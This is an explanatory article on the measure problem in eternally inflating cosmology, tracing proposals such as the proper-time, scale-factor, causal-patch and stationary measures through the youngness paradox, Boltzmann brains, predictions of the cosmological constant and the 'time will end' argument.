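# The measure problem: assigning probabilities in an infinite, eternally inflating multiverse

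## Eternal inflation, the first cutoffs and the youngness paradox, from 1983

The measure problem is how to assign probabilities to events in a universe so large that every possible event happens infinitely often. It arises in inflationary cosmology, the theory that a burst of exponential expansion came before the hot big bang. In almost all models of inflation, the expansion stops in some places but continues in others, so it never ends everywhere and keeps producing new regions like ours. Andrei Linde and his collaborators discovered the problem in the early 1990s, and physicists still disagree about the answer.

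### How inflation becomes eternal

Inflation needs a source of repulsive gravity, and a false vacuum supplies one. A false vacuum is a state of space with a high energy density that is not the lowest possible. Expansion dilutes ordinary matter but not this energy, so space keeps stretching at a steady exponential rate H, the Hubble rate, until the state decays. The energy then turns into hot particles, and an ordinary big bang follows. Guth, in *Eternal inflation and its implications* (2007), lists features of the universe that inflation explains. The visible universe holds about 10⁹⁰ particles, a number that is hard to get from a simple calculation unless it includes an exponential. Inflation provides one, and 60 or 70 successive stretchings by the factor e (about 2.718) are enough. The cosmic background radiation, the cooled glow of the big bang, is equally intense in all directions to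 one part in 100,000. On the inflationary account, the region we now see was small enough to reach a single temperature before inflation enlarged it.

A false vacuum decays much as a radioactive substance does, losing a fixed fraction in each interval of time. Unlike a lump of radium, it also grows while it decays. Linde and Noorbala (2010), in *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation*, put the balance in one equation. If V is the volume of false vacuum and κ its total decay rate, then

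dV/dt = (3H − κ)V,

with the 3 there because space stretches in three directions. Whenever 3H exceeds κ the volume grows exponentially for ever. According to Guth, any inflationary model that works at all has expansion far ahead of decay.

In Guth's illustration, a strip of false vacuum triples in length while a third of it decays into a region with its own big bang. This leaves two strips of false vacuum, each as long as the original. After another interval there are four, then eight, and each step adds new decayed regions, which Guth calls pocket universes. Our universe would be one of them. The multiverse is the whole inflating spacetime, including all its pockets.

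Paul Steinhardt found this behaviour in 1983 in "new" inflation, where the field that drives the expansion stays for a long time on a high-energy plateau. Later that year, Alexander Vilenkin showed that such models are generically eternal. Linde extended the result to models without a plateau in a paper of 14 August 1986. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука marked the paper's fortieth anniversary with *Сорок лет вечной инфляции* (2026) ("Forty years of eternal inflation"). In Linde's models the field rolls downhill from the start, while quantum fluctuations jolt it up or down. While space stretches by a factor of e, a region's volume grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, and the region splits into about 20 independent ones. If the chance of an upward jolt is greater than 1 in 20, then on average the field in more than one of these regions is at least as high on the hill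 as it was in the parent region, and inflation never ends. Guth considers the argument that inflation is eternal unassailable for new inflation and somewhat less rigorous for Linde's version.

### Infinity over infinity

In a finite universe relative probability is a matter of counting. If A happens N(A) times and B happens N(B) times, then

P(A)/P(B) = N(A)/N(B).

Eternal inflation makes both numbers on the right infinite, so their ratio is undefined. The problem is widespread, because quantum theory gives almost any event some small probability, and in an infinite multiverse all such events happen infinitely often. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, point out that the theory could then only distinguish possible events from impossible ones. To recover ordinary predictions, cosmologists must add a rule, called a measure,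 that gives finite relative frequencies to events that each occur infinitely often.

Vilenkin (2013), in *Global Structure of the Multiverse and the Measure Problem*, illustrates why the rule matters by asking what fraction of the whole numbers are even. In the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the fraction of even numbers among the first N tends to one half as N grows. If two odd numbers are listed before each even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, every whole number still appears exactly once, but the fraction tends to one third. Other orderings can give any fraction from zero to one.

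Whole numbers have a natural order, and one can avoid the problem by insisting on it. The corresponding approach for the multiverse would be to count events in the order in which they happen, but general relativity provides no preferred way of synchronising clocks in distant places. Two equally legitimate conventions can disagree about which pockets formed before a given moment. These disagreements persist however late the moment is chosen. Because the multiverse grows exponentially, most of the events counted so far always lie close to the boundary of the count, so the result depends on exactly where that boundary runs.

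### Choosing a clock by hand

Physicists chose their own clocks. According to Freivogel (2011), in *Making predictions in the multiverse*, Linde and his collaborators introduced several candidate time variables in 1993, and in 1995 Vilenkin proposed using such a variable as a cutoff for computing probabilities. This method, called a global time cutoff, starts with a finite patch of space. From each point of the patch, a geodesic, the path of a freely falling clock, extends into the future, with every clock set to zero at the start. The geodesics sweep out a finite region of spacetime before their clocks read t. The relative probability of A and B is the ratio of the number of A's to the number of B's in that region, in the limit as t goes to infinity. If the patch never runs into eternal inflation, the procedure is repeated with another.

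The main attraction of the method is that the limit does not depend on the starting patch. Suppose the clocks show proper time, the time on an ordinary clock carried along the path. Wherever the patch starts, some part of it eventually jumps to the vacuum with the highest expansion rate, and that vacuum and the regions that form from it then outgrow everything else. The different kinds of region settle into fixed proportions while their total volume keeps increasing. Early events become a vanishing share of the count, so the probabilities can be calculated without knowing how the universe began.

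Proper time and scale-factor time both give definite limits, but the limits can differ exponentially. In proper time, a region with Hubble rate H multiplies its volume by exp(3HΔt) during an interval Δt. Suppose one region expands twice as fast as another. While the slower region stretches by a factor of e¹⁰ in length, its volume grows by a factor of e³⁰ and the faster region's by e⁶⁰, which is about ten trillion times more. Scale-factor time advances by one unit for each factor of e in the expansion, so by definition both regions grow by the same factor in a given interval.

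The proper-time cutoff also has technical problems. Gravity focuses neighbouring geodesics until they cross, and beyond the crossing a single event has more than one clock reading. Freivogel sets these problems aside, arguing that the cutoff has a much worse defect.

### The youngness paradox

*The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* (2011) describes the defect using an imaginary survey of every civilisation in the multiverse at the present moment. If each were asked how long ago its part of the universe stopped inflating, nearly all would give a time far shorter than ours.

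The derivation takes only a few lines, and Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, give it in full. Let the number of pocket universes of our kind that have formed by time t grow as exp(λt). The fastest-expanding vacuum in the multiverse fixes λ, at three times its own Hubble rate. An observer who lives a time τ after her local big bang enters the count only if her pocket formed before t − τ. The number of observers at age τ is therefore

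N(τ) ∝ f(τ) exp[λ(t − τ)],

where f(τ) stands for how many observers a single pocket holds at that age. Comparing pockets younger by Δt with pockets of age τ gives

N(τ − Δt)/N(τ) = [f(τ − Δt)/f(τ)] × exp(λΔt).

The cutoff time t has cancelled, so a later cutoff gives the same result. Likewise, in a population that doubles every minute, at any moment half of all the members ever born arrived within the last minute, and only one in 1,024 is more than ten minutes old.

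Guth and Vanchurin estimate that the time constant 1/λ for the multiverse is around 10⁻³⁸ seconds if the fastest inflation takes place at the energy of grand unified theories, which merge three of the four forces of nature. Observers whose universe is one second younger than ours then outnumber us by a factor of exp(10³⁸). Biological differences in f are too small to offset this. Even if life were a billion times rarer in the younger pockets, the factor would shrink by only about exp(21).

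Max Tegmark applied this to the temperature of the background radiation, which astronomers can measure. The radiation cools as a pocket ages, so observers in younger pockets see a hotter sky. We see about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero (2.7 K). In *What does inflation really predict?* (2005), Tegmark put the probability of seeing less than 3 K at 10 to the power −10⁵⁶. His time constant is also near 10⁻³⁸ seconds, so the probability falls by some 10³⁸ powers of ten for each second of age. A universe at 3 K is about 12 billion years old, or 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, which gives a total of 4 × 10⁵⁵ powers of ten, roughly matching his figure.

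Freivogel gives a different number, saying we are exp(10⁶⁰) times more likely to live 13 billion years after our big bang than 13.7 billion. This comes from Freivogel's calculation with Bousso and Yang, which takes its fastest-expanding vacuum from string theory. That vacuum expands at close to the highest rate that makes physical sense, with a Hubble time near the Planck time of 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. The figures below come from applying the formula to each assumption.

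| Time constant 1/λ | Who assumes it | Factor for one second | Factor for 700 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³⁷ s | Guth | exp(10³⁷) | exp(2 × 10⁵³) |
| 10⁻³⁸ s | Guth and Vanchurin | exp(10³⁸) | exp(2 × 10⁵⁴) |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ s | Bousso and colleagues | exp(6 × 10⁴³) | exp(10⁶⁰) |

Any of these is enough to rule out the proper-time cutoff, despite the uncertainty about λ. The youngness bias becomes tolerable only when the time constant is billions of years long. Scale-factor time has a constant of that order, and *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* (2008) accordingly finds that the bias is very mild for this cutoff.

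Guth, who named the paradox, argued in *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics* that the proper-time rule implies there is almost certainly no civilisation in the visible universe more advanced than ours. Pockets old enough for a second civilisation to have got ahead are vastly outnumbered by younger ones. This would explain why searches for alien signals have found nothing, but Guth thought it more plausible that the probability rule was wrong. Bousso and colleagues argue that if even a minute's delay makes observers vastly rarer, the most common observers should be those that an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation assembles in the hot, dense early universe. They call these observers "Boltzmann babies" in their paper's title.

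One dissenting paper, *The Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2007), treats the paradox as an artefact of the choice of time coordinate. This argument holds only if no physical clock could order the births of the pockets, which requires a parent vacuum that is the same at every moment. As the paper notes, Garriga, Guth and Vilenkin had earlier concluded that the formation of pockets breaks this symmetry. If they are right, the paradox remains a physical problem.

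### Linde's repair

Linde (2007) thought the fault lay in when the counting starts. In *Towards a gauge invariant volume-weighted probability measure for eternal inflation*, he considers a false vacuum that decays along two routes, one with a longer final stretch of inflation. The first pockets on the long route appear later, by some delay Δt. From then on both kinds multiply at the same rate, as exp(λt), so the short route's earlier start gives it an advantage of exp(λΔt), which remains even as t goes to infinity.

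Linde's remedy, the stationary measure, resets the clock for each process to the moment when its growth becomes steady and compares the processes at equal times after that. The factor exp(λΔt) then cancels, and each route is weighted by the rate of decay in that direction multiplied by the growth in volume during the last stage of inflation. For the background radiation, this leaves a volume factor proportional to the inverse cube of the temperature. It favors 2.73 K over 2.9 K, the temperature we would have seen a billion years ago, by about 1.2 to 1. So slight a preference does not conflict with observation.

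Linde conceded that in a model with many vacua it might be hard to determine exactly when growth becomes steady, and that a small error in this time could cause a very large error in the probabilities. With a time constant of 10⁻³⁸ seconds, an error of 10⁻³⁶ seconds changes a ratio of probabilities by a factor of exp(100), or about 10⁴³.

Bousso and colleagues tried several ways of making the reset precise and found none that worked. One was to start the clock for each temperature when the average temperature of a pocket reaches that value. This cures the paradox in a perfectly uniform universe, but real pockets have slightly hot and cold spots. An observation loses much less statistical weight by being in an abnormally cold spot of a young pocket than by waiting for the pocket to cool. The correction boosts the cold spot's weight as if it had waited, so the prediction swings to the lowest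 possible temperature. Another version started the clock at the expected time of the first observation of each outcome, but then the chance of "spin up" plus the chance of "spin down" exceeds the chance of "up or down". A third version credited every observation to its pocket from birth. This removed the bias toward early observations but allowed an infinite number of Boltzmann brains, observers that form by chance fluctuation in nearly empty space.

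Linde, Vanchurin and Winitzki (2008), in *Stationary Measure in the Multiverse*, replied that the failed version for temperature was wrong to average over pockets with different histories before resetting the clock. They reset it separately for each history of quantum jolts during inflation, which they write as a string of ones and zeros, and only then add up the histories that lead to a given temperature. The measure then favors neither youth nor age, and they find no excess of Boltzmann brains. This answers the objection about hot and cold spots, but it makes the measure depend on a decision about which histories count as distinct. The three suggest that a later version might include only outcomes that someone could verify by direct measurement, or replace stationarity with something that has a simpler operational meaning. Freivogel wrote in a 2011 review that he had not been able to find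 in this work a relatively simple, well-defined modification that agrees with observation.

Linde and Noorbala had meanwhile offered a different kind of argument for it, based on a test of continuity. They built a toy universe in which the driving field starts at the top of a hill and goes left or right with equal probability. The two sides are alike except that inflation lasts longer on the right, stretching distances by an extra factor of exp(ΔN). In one variant, a barrier holds the field at the top until it escapes by quantum tunnelling, and inflation is eternal. In the other, there is no barrier, so the field rolls down, and a compact universe inflates for a while and later collapses. This second universe is finite, so one can count its galaxies without a measure. The right side has exp(3ΔN) times as many as the left, or about 20 times as many for ΔN = 1. Linde and Noorbala asked whether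 each measure gives the same ratio with the barrier and without it.

| Measure | Right-to-left ratio, inflation ends | Right-to-left ratio, inflation eternal |
|---|---|---|
| Proper-time cutoff | exp(3ΔN) | about exp(−3ΔN × H₀/Hₛ) |
| Scale-factor cutoff | exp(3ΔN) | 1 |
| Causal diamond | exp(3ΔN) if inflation is short, 1 if long | 1 |
| Stationary measure | exp(3ΔN) | exp(3ΔN) |

H₀ is the expansion rate at the top of the hill, and Hₛ is the rate on the slopes. The causal diamond is a measure that counts only what lies within reach of a single observer. Under the proper-time cutoff, adding the barrier turns longer inflation from a large advantage into a large handicap. Only the stationary measure gives the same result in both columns regardless of the length of inflation.

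How much this matters is debatable. Linde and Noorbala themselves say it need not count against the other three, which their inventors designed for eternal inflation and not for the finite case. Continuity is attractive in a rule, but no observation requires it. The toy model also lacks the many vacua that make the moment of steady growth hard to identify. A year later, Freivogel's survey listed only two proposals as still live, the scale-factor cutoff and a cutoff based on light cones, leaving out the stationary measure.

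## Rival measures and the Boltzmann brain test, 2005 to 2009

String theory made the measure problem urgent. The theory has no adjustable constants, but it seems to allow a "landscape" of perhaps 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua, each with its own particle physics and cosmological constant Λ, the energy density of empty space. Eternal inflation would produce pocket universes of every kind. In 2006 Vilenkin, in *A measure of the multiverse*, concluded that if this picture is right, we will never calculate all the constants of nature from first principles and can at best predict them statistically. Nobody can test such a theory without a measure. The proper-time cutoff had already failed because of the youngness paradox, and between 2005 and 2009 physicists developed several alternatives.

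### What each measure counts

In 2005 Garriga, Schwartz-Perlov and colleagues, in *Probabilities in the inflationary multiverse*, proposed the pocket-based measure, which counts pockets by size instead of by date and so needs no universal clock. A pocket's size is the volume of the patch of a starting surface from which geodesics later enter that pocket. Expansion drives the geodesics apart, so later pockets have smaller patches. The method counts all pockets above some minimum size, calculates each kind's share, and then lets the minimum shrink to zero. If a single false vacuum decays along several routes, the shares are proportional to the decay rates, as expected.

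Each pocket is infinite inside, so counting the observers within it requires a separate rule. Newly formed pockets all expand in the same way, whatever vacuum they contain. The measure therefore takes a ball of the same size in each pocket at a very early moment and counts all the observers who ever live in the region it grows into. Vilenkin wanted a measure that involved no arbitrary choices and did not depend on how inflation began. This measure meets both conditions, but Vilenkin pointed out that a rule giving every vacuum the same probability does too.

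Raphael Bousso took a different route. In 2006 Bousso, in *Holographic probabilities in eternal inflation*, began with a lesson from black holes. Physicists who describe the inside and the outside of a black hole at the same time run into paradoxes, among them the apparent destruction of information. The paradoxes disappear if they describe only what a single observer could measure. Distant pockets are out of contact with each other in much the same way, so Bousso gave up the global picture and followed one path through spacetime, from vacuum to vacuum, until it reached a vacuum that cannot decay. The causal patch measure counts only events that could send a signal to this path, and averages over the path's possible histories. (Bousso's first version used the causal diamond, which also leaves out events that no signal from the path could reach.)

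The result depends on where the path starts. In Bousso's example there are three vacua, A, B and Z. A always decays to B. B usually decays to Z, where the path ends, but it has a small chance of jumping back up to A. If that chance is 1 in 100, Bousso's formulas give these shares of all the vacua that the path enters:

| Path starts in | A | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 50% | 49.5% |
| B | 1% | 1% | 98% |

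The scale-factor cutoff keeps a global clock, scale-factor time. If τ is proper time and H the local expansion rate, then

dt = H dτ.

Andrea De Simone, Alan Guth, Michael Salem and Alexander Vilenkin first defined the cutoff carefully in 2008, in *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure*. They compare the geodesics to dust spread evenly over the starting surface. Expansion thins the dust in proportion to e⁻³ᵗ, and the count along each geodesic stops when the density falls to a chosen level. Since all vacua expand equally fast in scale-factor time, the one that decays most slowly, which cosmologists call the dominant vacuum, ends up with nearly all the inflating volume.

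Bousso later proposed a third kind of clock, light-cone time. The future light cone of an event is the region that light from the event could reach, and some of the geodesics from the starting surface enter it. If these come from a fraction ε of the starting volume, the time of the event is

t = −(1/3) ln ε.

Expansion dilutes the geodesics, so fewer of them enter the future light cone of a later event, which gives that event a larger t. Galaxies have little effect on t because most of the geodesics in a light cone never enter a galaxy. Vilenkin objected that this definition makes an event's time depend on what happens after it, since later events can change the size of its light cone.

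### Global and local measures that agree

The light-cone cutoff counts events across the whole multiverse, while the causal patch counts only those around a single path. In *Global-Local Duality in Eternal Inflation*, Bousso and Yang (2009) proved that the two measures give the same probabilities if the patches start in the right vacuum.

The proof uses the fact that an event lies in the causal patch of a path exactly when the path enters the event's future light cone, since both mean that a signal from the event can reach the path. If every geodesic from the starting surface defines a patch, the fraction of patches that contain a given event is the same ε that defines its light-cone time t, and so equals e⁻³ᵗ. The global cutoff, by contrast, gives equal weight to every event before the cutoff time.

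Patches therefore give less weight to late events. This doesn't change relative probabilities if the mix of events stays constant, because every kind of event then loses the same proportion of its weight. At late times the multiverse settles into a constant mix, in which the longest-lived vacuum of positive energy fills almost every horizon-sized region. Patches that start in this vacuum reproduce the global result.

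The scale-factor cutoff also has a local partner. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2008) showed in *Properties of the scale factor measure* that the cutoff is equivalent to counting events within a fixed physical volume around a single geodesic that starts in the longest-lived vacuum. The equivalence holds only where neighbouring geodesics keep moving apart. Nobody had found a natural local partner for the proper-time cutoff.

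These results reduced the number of independent proposals and suggested a starting vacuum for the causal patch. But that choice comes from the global picture, which the black hole argument gives a reason to distrust. Bousso and Yang also stressed that two measures can agree and both be wrong.

### The Boltzmann brain test

Empty space with a positive Λ is very slightly warm. For the observed Λ, De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*, give a temperature of 2.3 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Thermal fluctuations occasionally assemble complex objects, and an object of mass M appears at a rate of roughly

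exp(−M/T),

where M and T are in the same units. For one kilogram this comes to about exp(−3 × 10⁶⁹). The object could be a Boltzmann brain, complete with false memories of a life on Earth.

The rate at which Boltzmann brains form depends heavily on the vacuum and on what counts as a brain. A one-kilogram brain needs a vacuum whose horizon is at least about 10⁸ metres away, or tidal forces will stop it working. In the most favourable case, the rate for such a brain is exp(−10⁵¹). If any device that can store the roughly 10¹⁶ bits relevant to human thought counts as a brain, De Simone and colleagues cannot exclude a rate as high as exp(−10¹⁶), although they doubt that any real device could reach it.

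In a vacuum that lasts forever, Boltzmann brains eventually outnumber ordinary observers at even the smallest of these rates. A given region produces a finite number of ordinary observers, because its stars burn out and its matter thins away, but its volume keeps growing as e³ᵗ, where t is scale-factor time. After about 10⁶⁹ units of that time, the volume has grown by a factor of exp(3 × 10⁶⁹), which offsets the rate for a one-kilogram brain, and the number of brains then grows without limit.

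Some of these brains will have the same memories and thoughts as any given ordinary observer at a particular moment. If she cannot tell which she is, and the brains are vastly more numerous, she should expect to be one of them and her next observation to be incoherent. Because our observations stay orderly, most of the physicists working on measures rejected any measure in which Boltzmann brains predominate, though whether this reasoning can refute a theory is open to dispute.

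Don Page concluded that our vacuum must decay within a few Hubble times if the supply of Boltzmann brains is to stay finite. De Simone and colleagues quote his figure of about 20 billion years. If the vacuum decays at a rate κ per unit of scale-factor time, the surviving volume grows as exp[(3 − κ)t], by the same balance of growth and decay that makes inflation eternal. The supply of Boltzmann brains then stays finite only if κ is greater than 3.

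A measure can relax this bound because it counts pockets of all ages together. Under the scale-factor cutoff, a pocket that is t units old has grown in volume by e³ᵗ, but pockets of that age are rarer than new ones by almost exactly the same factor. Every age therefore contributes about the same volume, until decay removes the pockets after an average of 1/κ units. If brains form at a rate κ_BB, measured in the same way as κ, the ratio of brains to ordinary observers in that vacuum is roughly

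N_BB / N_ordinary ~ κ_BB / κ.

For a landscape of many vacua, De Simone and five co-authors derived

N_BB / N_ordinary ~ max_j {κ_j^BB s_j} / max_i {Σ_k κ_ik s_k}.

Here s_j is the share of volume in vacuum j, and κ_ik is the rate at which vacuum k turns into vacuum i. The top line picks out the vacuum that makes the most brains, and the bottom line picks out the habitable vacuum that forms most often. The exponents are so large that any factor between exp(−10¹⁴) and exp(10¹⁴) is negligible. Such factors include the number of vacua, and even a chance as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ that life evolves in a region as large as the visible universe.

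With some plausible assumptions about the landscape, the formula reduces to the condition that every vacuum must decay faster than it makes Boltzmann brains. If nothing lighter than a kilogram counts as a brain, our vacuum could last for nearly exp(3 × 10⁶⁹) years, compared with Page's 20 billion.

The condition is stricter for the dominant vacuum. Habitable pockets descend from it through at least one jump to a vacuum of higher energy. Such jumps are extremely rare, so the dominant vacuum has vastly more volume than all its descendants, and Boltzmann brains must form in it more slowly than the jumps occur. If its energy is similar to ours, the jump rate is of order exp(−10¹²²). De Simone and colleagues think the dominant vacuum can probably meet this condition only if it produces no brains at all, for instance because its physics does not allow complex structures.

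The causal patch passes the test under nearly the same conditions. The patch has a fixed size in a given vacuum, so Boltzmann brains accumulate only while the vacuum survives. The pocket-based measure has no such limit because it follows a growing region forever. According to *Freak observers and the measure of the multiverse*, the measure's inventors intended to count only regular observers, who evolve in the aftermath of a pocket's formation. This excludes Boltzmann brains by definition but doesn't explain why an observer should be certain that she is a regular one.

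Nobody knows whether string theory satisfies the decay condition. Freivogel wrote in 2011 that it appeared to, but that physicists could discover otherwise at any time. A single long-lived vacuum that produces Boltzmann brains could make the prediction fail for the whole multiverse.

### The density contrast and the starting state

De Simone and colleagues compared the main proposals in 2008, with the following results.

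| Measure | Boltzmann brains | Density contrast | Depends on the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket-based | Apparently too many | Runs to extremes | No |
| Stationary | Avoided | Runs to extremes | No |
| Causal patch | Avoided if vacua decay fast enough | No problem | Yes |
| Scale-factor cutoff | Avoided if vacua decay fast enough | No problem | No |

The density contrast, Q, is the relative size of the ripples in the early universe that grew into galaxies. The pocket-based measure multiplies a pocket's weight by the volume that inflation creates inside it, which grows exponentially with the length of inflation. The parameters that set this length also affect Q, so the measure gives more weight to either very large or very small values of Q, depending on the model. We observe a value comfortably within the range that allows life. Cosmologists call this mismatch the Q catastrophe,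 and a similar one arises for the strength of gravity. Linde's stationary measure has the same problem because it also gives more weight to greater growth in volume during the last stage of inflation.

The scale-factor cutoff avoids it through another cancellation. N extra stretchings multiply a pocket's volume by e³ᴺ, but they also delay its observers by N units of time. Pockets that start early enough for those observers to appear before the cutoff are rarer by almost the same factor. A causal patch excludes any volume beyond the horizon of its single path.

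The difference may be observable. Inflation flattens space, and the remaining curvature falls as e⁻²ᴺ, where N is the number of e-folds of inflation. A measure that strongly favors long inflation predicts curvature too small to detect, while the scale-factor cutoff allows a detectable amount.

The last column of the table is less decisive. De Simone and colleagues found it unattractive for a measure to depend on the starting state when eternal inflation becomes independent of it. Bousso had argued earlier that we have no theoretical or observational grounds for requiring this independence, and that the starting state is a separate problem. No data bear on this disagreement, and authors' rankings tend to favor their own proposals. Guth and Vilenkin, who had helped to define the scale-factor cutoff, were among those who judged it free of all these defects. In the same year, Bousso, Freivogel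 and Yang called the causal diamond the most successful measure so far. Linde is a partial exception, since he co-wrote the paper that lists the Q problem of his own stationary measure.

### Predicting the cosmological constant

The observed Λ is about 10⁻¹²³ in the natural units of quantum gravity, where one would expect a number near 1. In 1987 Steven Weinberg proposed an explanation based on selection. A much larger Λ would have driven matter apart before galaxies could form. If Λ varies from place to place, observers should therefore find a value small enough for galaxies to form, but not much smaller. Weinberg expected astronomers to detect a nonzero Λ before long, and they did so in 1998.

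Weinberg's argument leaves a wide range open. Depending on the assumptions, life might tolerate a Λ up to 1,000 times larger than ours, and the measure determines how probable each value in the range is. For the scale-factor cutoff, De Simone, Guth, Salem and Vilenkin calculated

P(Λ) ∝ ∫ F(τ_c − Δτ) e^(γt*) dt*,

with the integral running over all times t* before the cutoff. Here t* is when inflation ends in a pocket, and γ, which is very close to 3, is the growth rate of the multiverse. F is the fraction of matter in large galaxies, and τ_c is the pocket's age at the cutoff. Δτ allows five billion years for observers to evolve. The formula also assumes that all values of Λ in the narrow habitable range are equally common among the pockets.

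A large Λ starts exponential expansion early, and the expansion soon reaches the scale-factor cutoff, leaving little time for observers to appear. Values more than about ten times the observed one become very improbable. The causal patch measure suppresses them to a similar degree. If only positive values are allowed, the observed Λ fits the scale-factor prediction very well. Under the pocket-based measure, it lies between one and two standard deviations from the mean, an acceptable but weaker fit.

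The assumption of equal frequency could fail. In some models of the landscape, the rare jumps out of the dominant vacuum lead overwhelmingly to a few favoured vacua. Only a few values of Λ would then have significant probability, and one as small as ours would probably not be among them. Delia Schwartz-Perlov and collaborators calculated that this problem disappears for some reasonable parameter values, but physicists do not know whether string theory's parameters fall in that range.

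Collapsing regions cause another problem, because scale-factor time nearly stops inside a galaxy, where space no longer expands, and runs backwards where geodesics converge. The 2008 definition counts an event if it lies on any geodesic that has not yet reached the cutoff. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang noticed that the original prediction had applied this rule to collapsing pockets but not to galaxies. When they applied it to both, an observation made today counted as if it had happened when the first clumps of matter collapsed. The preferred Λ then rose to as much as 5,000 times the observed value. Letting Q vary worsened the mismatch, because a universe with three times our Q and 27 times our Λ became 729 times as likely as ours.

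De Simone and colleagues responded by considering clocks that average over galaxies. One option is to remove from the count everything in the future light cone of any point on the cutoff surface. Emptier regions reach the cutoff first, and their future light cones soon cover the galaxies around them, so later events in those galaxies are not counted either. This restores something close to the original prediction, but there are other ways to average, and none is clearly the natural one.

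A negative Λ makes a whole pocket collapse. Its scale factor may never reach the cutoff, in which case the measure counts everything up to the final crunch and gives such pockets extra weight. Vilenkin and Yamada (2019), in *4-volume cutoff measure of the multiverse*, proposed a clock that cannot run backwards. It records the total volume of spacetime that a small bundle of geodesics has swept out:

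Ω = ∫ a³ dτ,

where a is the scale factor. Ω goes on increasing even while a shrinks. In steadily expanding space it is close to a³/3H, so the new measure largely agrees with the scale-factor cutoff, including on Boltzmann brains. It still needs the light-cone correction to cope with galaxies.

The new clock weakens the preference for negative Λ but doesn't remove it. Vilenkin and Yamada put the probability of a positive value at 3% under the scale-factor cutoff and 8% under their own. Both figures assume that life does as well in a collapsing pocket as in an expanding one, although in a collapsing pocket galaxies would merge more and more often, stars would pass close to planetary systems, and nearby supernovae would become more frequent. The 2008 calculation had shown that the observed Λ falls just within two standard deviations of the mean if life can arise right up to the crunch, but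 fits very well if life stops arising once contraction begins.

The light-cone cutoff favors negative values of Λ far more strongly, and Vilenkin and Yamada call the preference overwhelming. Bousso and Yang had suggested that light-cone time might not apply to regions where Λ is zero or negative, because the theoretical argument for it is weakest there.

Even for positive Λ, the early successes have not proved robust. Newer studies track star formation instead of using the mass in large galaxies as a proxy for observers. In such studies from 2018 and 2024, the median predicted Λ is above the observed value under some measures and below it under others.

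## The dispute over whether any cutoff is coherent, 2010 to 2026

Through 2009, physicists tested each cutoff by comparing its predictions with observation. In 2010 they began to argue about the more basic question of whether probabilities defined by a cutoff make sense at all. Every cutoff sets a boundary in spacetime that some observers' lives cross.

### The argument that time will end

Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010), in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, treated the cutoff as a real end to the lives it interrupts. Suppose every observer looks at a watch at one o'clock and again at two, and dies soon afterwards. Some observers see one o'clock before the cutoff but would reach two o'clock only after it, so the count includes more sightings of one o'clock than of two. If probabilities are relative frequencies within the count, a person who has just seen one o'clock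 has some chance of never seeing two, even though nothing nearby threatens her life. Bousso and his colleagues concluded that she might run into the end of time.

Moving the cutoff later does not remove this chance. Let the number of births before time t grow as exp(γt), and let every life last for an interval Δt on the same clock. Anyone who has died before t was born before t − Δt, so

deaths/births = exp[γ(t − Δt)]/exp(γt) = exp(−γΔt).

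The time t cancels, so the ratio stays below 1 however late the cutoff is. A fraction 1 − exp(−γΔt) of all observers born before the cutoff are still alive at the cutoff. In scale-factor time, which measures expansion, γ is close to 3 and a life of 80 years lasts about 6 × 10⁻⁹ units. About one person in 60 million would therefore reach the cutoff while still alive.

Bousso and colleagues find that the chance of time ending becomes large over cosmic times. With the scale-factor cutoff, the chance of surviving falls in inverse proportion to the volume of space, so it reaches one half when the volume has doubled, 3.3 billion years from now. Under the causal patch measure, time ends for observers when they leave the region that can send signals to the chosen path. The median time left is 3.7 billion years, and the average is 5.3 billion. Under the proper-time cutoff, time would almost certainly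 end within the next second. This is another form of the youngness paradox, and our continued existence rules out that cutoff.

Under the causal patch and light-cone measures, nobody would see anyone else reach the cutoff. An observer who could see this happen to another system would be in that system's causal future, and so would reach the cutoff before the signal arrived. Bousso and colleagues offer a physical picture of the cutoff for the causal patch, whose edge is a horizon with a temperature, like that of a black hole. An outsider describes matter that falls into a black hole as being heated and scrambled at the horizon, and they make the radical suggestion that this could happen to us at the edge of the patch.

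Bousso and colleagues use two exponentially growing civilisations to answer the objection that the interrupted lives are an artefact of stopping the count. In one, births stop on a certain date and everyone already alive lives out a full life. In the other, a comet kills everybody on that date. A historian whose records end before then can't tell the two cases apart, because both sets of records show many people who have seen one o'clock but not yet two. Only the complete record shows whether their lives are really cut short. In eternal inflation there is no complete record to consult, because the relative frequencies in it are undefined. On this view, the cutoff defines the population rather than sampling from a larger one.

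The conclusion rests on three premises, and anyone certain that time cannot end must reject at least one:

- Probabilities in a finite universe are relative frequencies.
- In an infinite universe, a purely geometric cutoff defines them.
- The universe is eternally inflating.

The second looks the easiest to give up. A cutoff surface could bend around every person and clock without interrupting any of them, but it would have to take account of matter as well as geometry, and Bousso and colleagues knew of no well-defined rule that does this. They also point out that the causal patch's best prediction already depends on the end of time. The measure favors a cosmological constant that begins to dominate at about the time when observers live. If an equally numerous generation lived ten times later, the prediction would fail unless the count left out most of that generation, which it does because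 time has ended for them.

### The sleepers

The argument grew out of a paradox that Alan Guth had described to the four physicists and published with Vanchurin in 2011. An experimenter flips a fair coin to decide which of two subjects naps for, say, a minute and which for an hour. Neither subject learns the result. During the 59 minutes between the two wakings, the volume of space and the number of such experiments in the multiverse both grow by a factor Z. Each subject wakes not knowing how long he has slept and has to estimate the probability that his nap was the short one.

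The coin suggests one half, but the count does not. Suppose that Z is 9 and that 100 experiments began more than an hour before the cutoff. Then 900 began more than a minute before it. The count contains 900 wakings from short naps and 100 from long ones, so

P(short nap) = Z/(Z + 1) = 0.9.

If the subject then goes back to sleep and wakes again just over an hour after the coin toss, whichever nap he had, the count returns to one half. At the present rate of expansion, under the scale-factor cutoff, Z exceeds 1 by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for naps that differ by 59 minutes. For Z to reach 9, the naps would have to differ by about 11 billion years.

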